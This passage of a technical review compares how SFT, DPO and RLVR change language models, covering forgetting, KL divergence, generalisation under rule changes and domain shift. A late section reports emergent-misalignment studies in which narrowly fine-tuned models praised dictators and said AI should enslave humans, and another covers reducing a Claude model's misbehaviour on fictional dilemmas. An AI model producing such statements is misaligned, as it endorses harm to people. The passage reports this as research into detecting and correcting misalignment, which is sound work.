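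DPO may also change different weights from SFT. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), DPO's update was smaller than SFT's but had a higher rank, and was nearly at right angles to it. However, the DPO run used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and about a fortieth of its data. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares gradients instead, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the entries in DPO's gradient difference were near zero, compared with 4 to 20% in the SFT gradient. The paper attributes this to gradients cancelling for words that the chosen and rejected responses share. The two findings are compatible because an update with few nonzero entries can still have full rank, as a diagonal matrix does.

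On this evidence, DPO's effect on weights is neither confined to one direction nor evenly spread. This does not show how hidden states change, since in GPT-2 many tiny weight changes produced one fairly consistent shift in them.

### Equal outputs can hide different internals

Two models can give identical probabilities for every possible text and still differ inside. For example, if one model's hidden states before the output matrix are twice as large as the other's and its output vectors are half as long, the logits are the same. This difference never affects the output, but others can. Suppose one model has learned that the museum is closed on Mondays, and another has learned to answer "No" to any question about a museum. Both may give "No" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether the museum is open on Monday, so it takes a question about another day, such as Tuesday, to tell them apart.

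Yang and colleagues built an alternative to DPO that leaves the weights unchanged and instead shifts the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, it brought the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO. But the two methods had different side effects. When the models continued Wikipedia sentences, the edited model's output overlapped less with the real text than the DPO model's did (0.196 against 0.221).

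Looking inside the model can reveal such differences, but probes are easy to overinterpret. For example, a hidden state might contain one number for whether a statement is true and another for its length, with later layers using only the length. A probe could then detect truth perfectly, even though changing the truth number would never change an answer. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies its label, such as swear words in comments that people marked as toxic.

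Intervening on hidden states tests whether the information in them affects the model's output, but the result can depend on the kind of intervention. When Du and colleagues added the Llama base model's refusal direction to its own hidden states, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%. Removing the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. The direction can therefore cause refusals, but most of the base model's refusals apparently do not depend on it.

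A large push may also give a hidden state values that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the result shows what the model can do under unusual conditions. Patching in states from a tuned model reduces this problem because those states occur in practice. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because the patched state is then processed by different layers, or alongside different hidden states, than in the tuned model.

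## Tests of behaviour beyond the training prompts

Most prompts a tuned model receives were not in its tuning data. Training affects the answers to those prompts too, but neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss controls how. Researchers have therefore looked for a measurement on the training task that predicts behaviour elsewhere. The best-studied candidate is the KL divergence between the model before and after training.

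### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RLVR cause in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense and programming. RLVR improved performance on the new task and left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more, most sharply after training on mathematics.

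For each copy, they also estimated

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ is the model after it, and the average runs over prompts $x$ from the new task. Copies with a larger divergence had forgotten more, whichever method had trained them. A quadratic curve in this one quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, although its calculation uses no prompt from the old tasks.

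The result was cleaner for a small image network that first learned to recognise digits and clothing, then trained on digits alone, with any even label counting as correct for an even digit. The same kind of curve explained 96% of the variation in how much of the clothing task the network forgot. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%, and changes in the network's activations explained 52 to 55%.

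The digit task also shows why RLVR changes a model less. Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to "9". Several distributions would score 100%.

| Distribution | "4" | "8" | "9" | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The network's own correct answers | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always "4" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
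| Always "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

SFT moves the network to whichever labels the dataset contains. RLVR reweights answers that the network already gives, which tends to move it towards the distribution in the table's second row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no perfectly accurate distribution is closer to the starting model's than this one. They also prove that, under some further conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution the network can represent. The proofs and the table average the divergence over the new model's probabilities, whereas the forgetting curve uses the old model's. The choice made little difference in the image network, where the version in the proofs explained 93% of the variation.

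If forgetting depends on divergence, SFT with the right labels should cause as little forgetting as RLVR. The researchers worked out the labels that minimise divergence, and SFT on them caused even less forgetting than RLVR. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. In these experiments, forgetting depended more on the distribution the model learned than on the loss used to train it.

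The experiments did not include DPO, but they did include SimPO, a similar preference loss without a reference model. Training with SimPO on correct and incorrect answers that the model had not generated itself caused about as much forgetting as SFT. An on-policy method that only reinforces correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full RLVR. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on whether the model generated the responses than on whether training also uses incorrect ones. This suggests that DPO on off-policy pairs could cause as much forgetting as SFT, though its reference model might reduce it.

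### Where the prediction fails

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for RLVR in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of the tasks was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Before training on it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat GPT-4 in 41.6% of comparisons on ordinary chat prompts. It won none after SFT and 42.0% after RLVR.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. Each cell in the table gives the average fall in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL divergence in brackets.

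| Training task | SFT on a larger model's answers | SFT on its own correct answers | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 6.2 (47.8) | 3.0 (25.0) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| MMLU | 11.9 (9.2) | 14.0 (3.0) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Countdown | 29.5 (846.6) | 19.5 (896.1) | 0.9 (34.9) |

In every row, RLVR has the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. But the divergence from RLVR on Countdown was more than ten times as large as that from SFT on the model's own MMLU answers, while the loss was 0.9 points compared with 14.0. For MMLU and Countdown, the kind of SFT with the larger divergence has the smaller loss. A large gap in KL between two runs on the same task is informative, but a given KL does not correspond to a fixed loss of ability.

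*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) casts even more doubt on the link between KL and forgetting. It trains tuned models on either news-style passages about invented events or biomedical articles, then measures how far their scores fall on IFEval and a mathematics test. The correlations between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, but each comes from only six runs, so even their signs are uncertain.

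The gains from earlier tuning were a better guide to what a model would lose in further training. After training on the news passages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 15.5% to 40.9% on questions about the new facts, but its mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, slightly below the base model's 27.4%. Its score barely changed on a science exam where the earlier tuning had made little difference. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gains from tuning and the losses from further training ranged from 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Further training could improve scores where the base model had been better than the tuned one. Qwen3-8B had dropped from 56.5% to 47.4% on one reasoning benchmark during its original tuning, and training on the news passages brought it back to 53.9%.

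Both variables in these correlations are calculated using the tuned model's score, so measurement noise inflates the correlations somewhat, but noise can't explain a fall of 25 points in mathematics. The pattern suggests that further training partly undoes earlier tuning. A KL divergence on the new documents can't show this, because it doesn't identify which abilities came from which stage.

Even when divergence is measured on the old tasks, a bigger change in probabilities need not mean worse answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on the old tasks were further from the original's than after SFT alone, but it had kept more of its old abilities. They explain this by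 the internal circuits that survived training. Their result concerns one small model and doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor, which uses prompts from the new task.

Models can also forget during RLVR. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual mathematics prompts from the training set and finds that models lose some solutions while gaining others. These losses limited the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, and the share of problems that a model could solve within 32 attempts fell.

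### Why a model's own answers help

A common explanation of forgetting treats a model as a mixture of an old distribution and a new one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the SFT loss is lowest when the old part has no weight, because the SFT data come only from the new task. RLVR samples from the model itself, so it can move the new part into place without changing the old part. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with two bell curves, SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old task by the time it had gained 90% on the new one, whereas the reinforcement learning objective kept the old curve largely intact. The result depends on the model's starting shape, since reinforcement learning lost slightly more than SFT when the model was a single bell curve.

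The simulation leaves out prompts. In a real model, a request for a poem and an arithmetic puzzle are different inputs, so their answers don't compete for the same probability. A model could in principle learn to solve the puzzle perfectly and still write the same poems as before. Forgetting must come from the weights the model uses for both prompts, which the simulation's mixture doesn't represent.

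The advice to train on on-policy data has better support than the theory behind it. Chen and colleagues usually got similar results from RLVR without a KL penalty, so the penalty isn't the main reason RLVR causes less forgetting than SFT. SFT still caused substantial forgetting when it used answers that the original model had generated once, but much less when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of on-policy data without generating answers at every step.

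### Following a changed rule

Another test of behaviour on new prompts is whether a skill survives a change in the task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule in each. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule in both tests.

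The table shows success under the new rule. For navigation, it is the share of correct individual steps.

| Task | Before | After RLVR | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

SFT caused large losses, while the gains from RLVR were modest. After RLVR, the model still fails 85% of card games, so it has not learned arithmetic that works under any rule. Chu and colleagues also had to run SFT before RLVR because the model's output format was otherwise too unstable. The figures are success rates, so they don't show how training changed token probabilities. Those probabilities could help distinguish between two explanations for the 1.3% success rate. The model might still give "northeast" nearly all the probability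 when the prompt allows only "left" and "right", or it might choose the wrong one of the permitted words.

Several later papers attribute the problem to the SFT data rather than the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that read images and text, and proposes filtering the data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot much more after training on them than Qwen3-14B did, presumably because Qwen3-14B already wrote more like Qwen3-32B. On a hard science exam outside the training domain, Qwen3-14B with SFT scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

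*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that SFT can generalise. Ma and Anand taught Qwen3-8B to write programs that transform coloured grids, in a small language that the model could not use beforehand. The training data contained 450 programs with a single function and 100 that combined two. They then tested the model on 500 new two-function tasks, and counted a task as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right.

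The model solved more tasks when its training examples didn't allow a shortcut. It solved 18.3% when the training programs needed two functions and the researchers had chosen the grids in each prompt to rule out simpler solutions (16.4% if a seventh run, which failed to train properly, is included). With carelessly chosen grids, it solved 6.9%, and when a single function could have replaced the two, it solved less than 1%. RLVR didn't make up for missing examples. A model that had seen only single-function programs before RLVR solved at most 1% of the two-function tasks afterwards.

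This suggests another interpretation of the card game results. If every SFT example uses the same rule, a model can ignore the rule in the prompt and still fit the data perfectly. The RLVR prompts had the same defect, but RLVR may have done less damage because it changed the model less. SFT on examples with several different rules would be a fairer test of whether SFT itself leads to memorising.

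Another reply is that the problem comes from the SFT loss giving every token equal weight. In the experiments with news passages, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 23.9% in mathematics after training with equal weights and 36.3% with a scheme that gives unlikely tokens less weight, compared with 37.2% before this training. The scheme lowered the score on the new facts by less than three points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the mathematics score only from 24.5% to 26.5%, compared with 49.9% originally. Changing the weights can therefore help, but not reliably, and these experiments tested forgetting rather than changed rules.

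### Preference tuning in a new domain

The broadest evidence on DPO comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT and five preference methods in one domain and tested them in another. The domain pairs were Reddit posts and news articles for summarisation, engineering and cooking for question answering, and cybercrime and violence for harmful requests. A judge model compared answers with human-written ones, and an automated filter flagged unsafe answers. The study doesn't report token probabilities.

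The table gives Llama's win rates against human-written summaries. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, used here with a learned reward model.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO, on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
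| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |

Karouzos and colleagues stress the gap between the two columns, which is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO, and call offline methods such as DPO "highly brittle under domain shift". The Llama results in the second column don't support this, because DPO on Reddit data improved news summaries by 22 points over SFT and ended within a point of GRPO. DPO's gap is large because it improved Reddit summaries even more. For Olmo 3, after SFT on both domains, DPO scored 66.9% on news and GRPO 55.9%. A small gap can mean that a method improved summaries little in either domain.

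The safety results have a similar problem. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime raised Llama's safety score only from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. The gains from training were small, but they carried over fully to violence. When safety training did work within its own domain, it could also transfer well. KTO, which uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, brought Olmo 3 to 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence without any examples of violent requests.

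Training on a larger model's answers to prompts from the new domain gave the best scores. DPO used these answers as the chosen responses and the original human answers as the rejected ones. Ten percent of the data worked about as well as all of it. However, a judge that favours the larger model's style would give high scores after this training regardless of what else the model learned. The very high score on Reddit posts after training on news summaries suggests that style raised the scores to some degree.

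The summaries also became less varied. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.07 to 0.08 after SFT or an offline preference method on the larger model's answers. About 10% of summaries from the last group followed a template that began "The article discusses". The tuned model had copied this template from the larger model, which used it in 10.5% of its summaries. It appeared in about 0.2% of human-written summaries.

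One result looks like likelihood displacement. SFT on the larger model's safe answers brought Olmo 3's safety scores to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. DPO on pairs that used the same answers as the chosen responses then lowered the scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. Razin and colleagues saw a similar drop when DPO made preferred refusals less likely, but nobody measured whether the chosen answers became less likely here, so the cause is unconfirmed. Llama didn't show the same drop.

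Judges' scores can also conceal a model's failure to adapt its style to a new subject. Models trained on engineering answers scored about as well on cooking questions, but some of their answers explained how to roast a turkey as if it were an engineering problem about heat and fat. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the scores of models trained only on engineering fell by three to four points.

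### When the reference answer becomes less likely

Ma and Anand measured both probabilities and behaviour, so the two can be compared directly. They applied RLVR to three models that had already learned two-function programs through SFT. One model wrote only the program, and the other two wrote reasoning first, in different formats. They then used teacher forcing to compute the log-probability of the reference program for each test task. The table shows the two-function tasks, with the change in log-probability measured at the best checkpoint.

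| SFT format | Solved before RLVR | Best checkpoint | End of training | Change in log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 35.2% | 36.4% | 32.0% | −0.005 |
| Reasoning from the grids | 23.0% | 26.8% | 23.8% | −0.024 |
| Explanation of the program | 25.6% | 28.6% | 27.0% | −0.031 |

In all three models, the reference programs became less likely, including those for tasks with three and four functions. Yet at the best checkpoints, the models solved more two-function tasks within 64 attempts.

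Both effects are small. For a 20-token program, a fall of 0.005 per token makes the whole program about 10% less likely. Only the improvement from 23.0% to 26.8% is statistically clear. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints by their scores on the same tasks, which makes an increase more likely. One model performed worse at the end of training than at the start.

The reference program can become less likely while the success rate rises, because several programs can solve the same task. Suppose the reference program has a probability of 0.010 and another correct program has a probability of 0.002. If training changes these to 0.009 and 0.006, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 54% to 62%. Ma and Anand think the models may have shifted towards other correct programs, but they didn't compare the programs themselves and note that the data also fit other explanations.

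A model's chance of success is at least the probability it gives to any one correct answer, so a large enough rise in that probability guarantees better performance. A fall alone does not show that performance got worse, because other correct answers may have become more likely. In the same study, SFT on a hundred two-function examples raised both the average log-probability of the test programs, from −3.51 to −0.53 per token, and the share of tasks solved, from zero to about 20%.

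A model's confidence in its own output is a much worse guide. During RLVR, one model's log-probability per token rose by 0.02 for its correct programs and by 0.07 for its incorrect ones, while the share of solved tasks hardly changed. The models from two SFT runs with low final training loss were more confident in their own programs than those from the successful runs, but solved fewer than 5% of the tasks.

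### Narrow training with broad effects

SFT on a narrow set of examples can also change behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised dictators, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After the same training, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was about 5%. A 2026 version of the study in *Nature* reports rates as high as 50%.

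These rates come from a judge model's grades of generated answers. The rates on the selected questions also overstate how often the behaviour occurs, since GPT-4o's rate was only about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance.

The most informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on this version produced almost no misalignment. SFT raised the probability of the same code in both versions, so that increase can't by itself explain the misalignment, which also depended on the context in which the code appeared.

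Later work supports the idea that models learn a general trait because it fits the data more easily than a narrow rule. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice. Ordinary SFT made the models misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers had to add a KL penalty on prompts about other subjects to keep the bad advice within medicine. The general solution also fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a weight update of the same size. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature for a toxic character that helped control the misalignment, which they reversed with a few hundred harmless examples.

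The KL penalty in this experiment worked because it used prompts outside the training domain. A divergence measured only on medical questions would have been large for both the narrow and the general solution, so it couldn't have shown which one the model had learned.

### Teaching good behaviour

Good behaviour learned in training can also spread to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

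Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it didn't improve the results of separate audits. This is what we would expect if the model had learned only how to respond to one kind of scenario. The evidence is again behavioural. If the researchers had measured only the probability of good answers to test-like prompts, this training would probably have looked successful, because SFT raises those probabilities.

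The contrast resembles the results with grid programs, where SFT generalised only if the examples ruled out a simpler explanation. A model may be able to fit a set of similar scenarios by learning only a habit, but may find it hard to fit advice on many different dilemmas without learning something about ethics. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two studies differ in almost every other respect.

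Such success doesn't seem to be typical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises the team's experience rather than measuring how often training fails. It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that some training carries over but provide no way to predict which training will from the training data or the probabilities.
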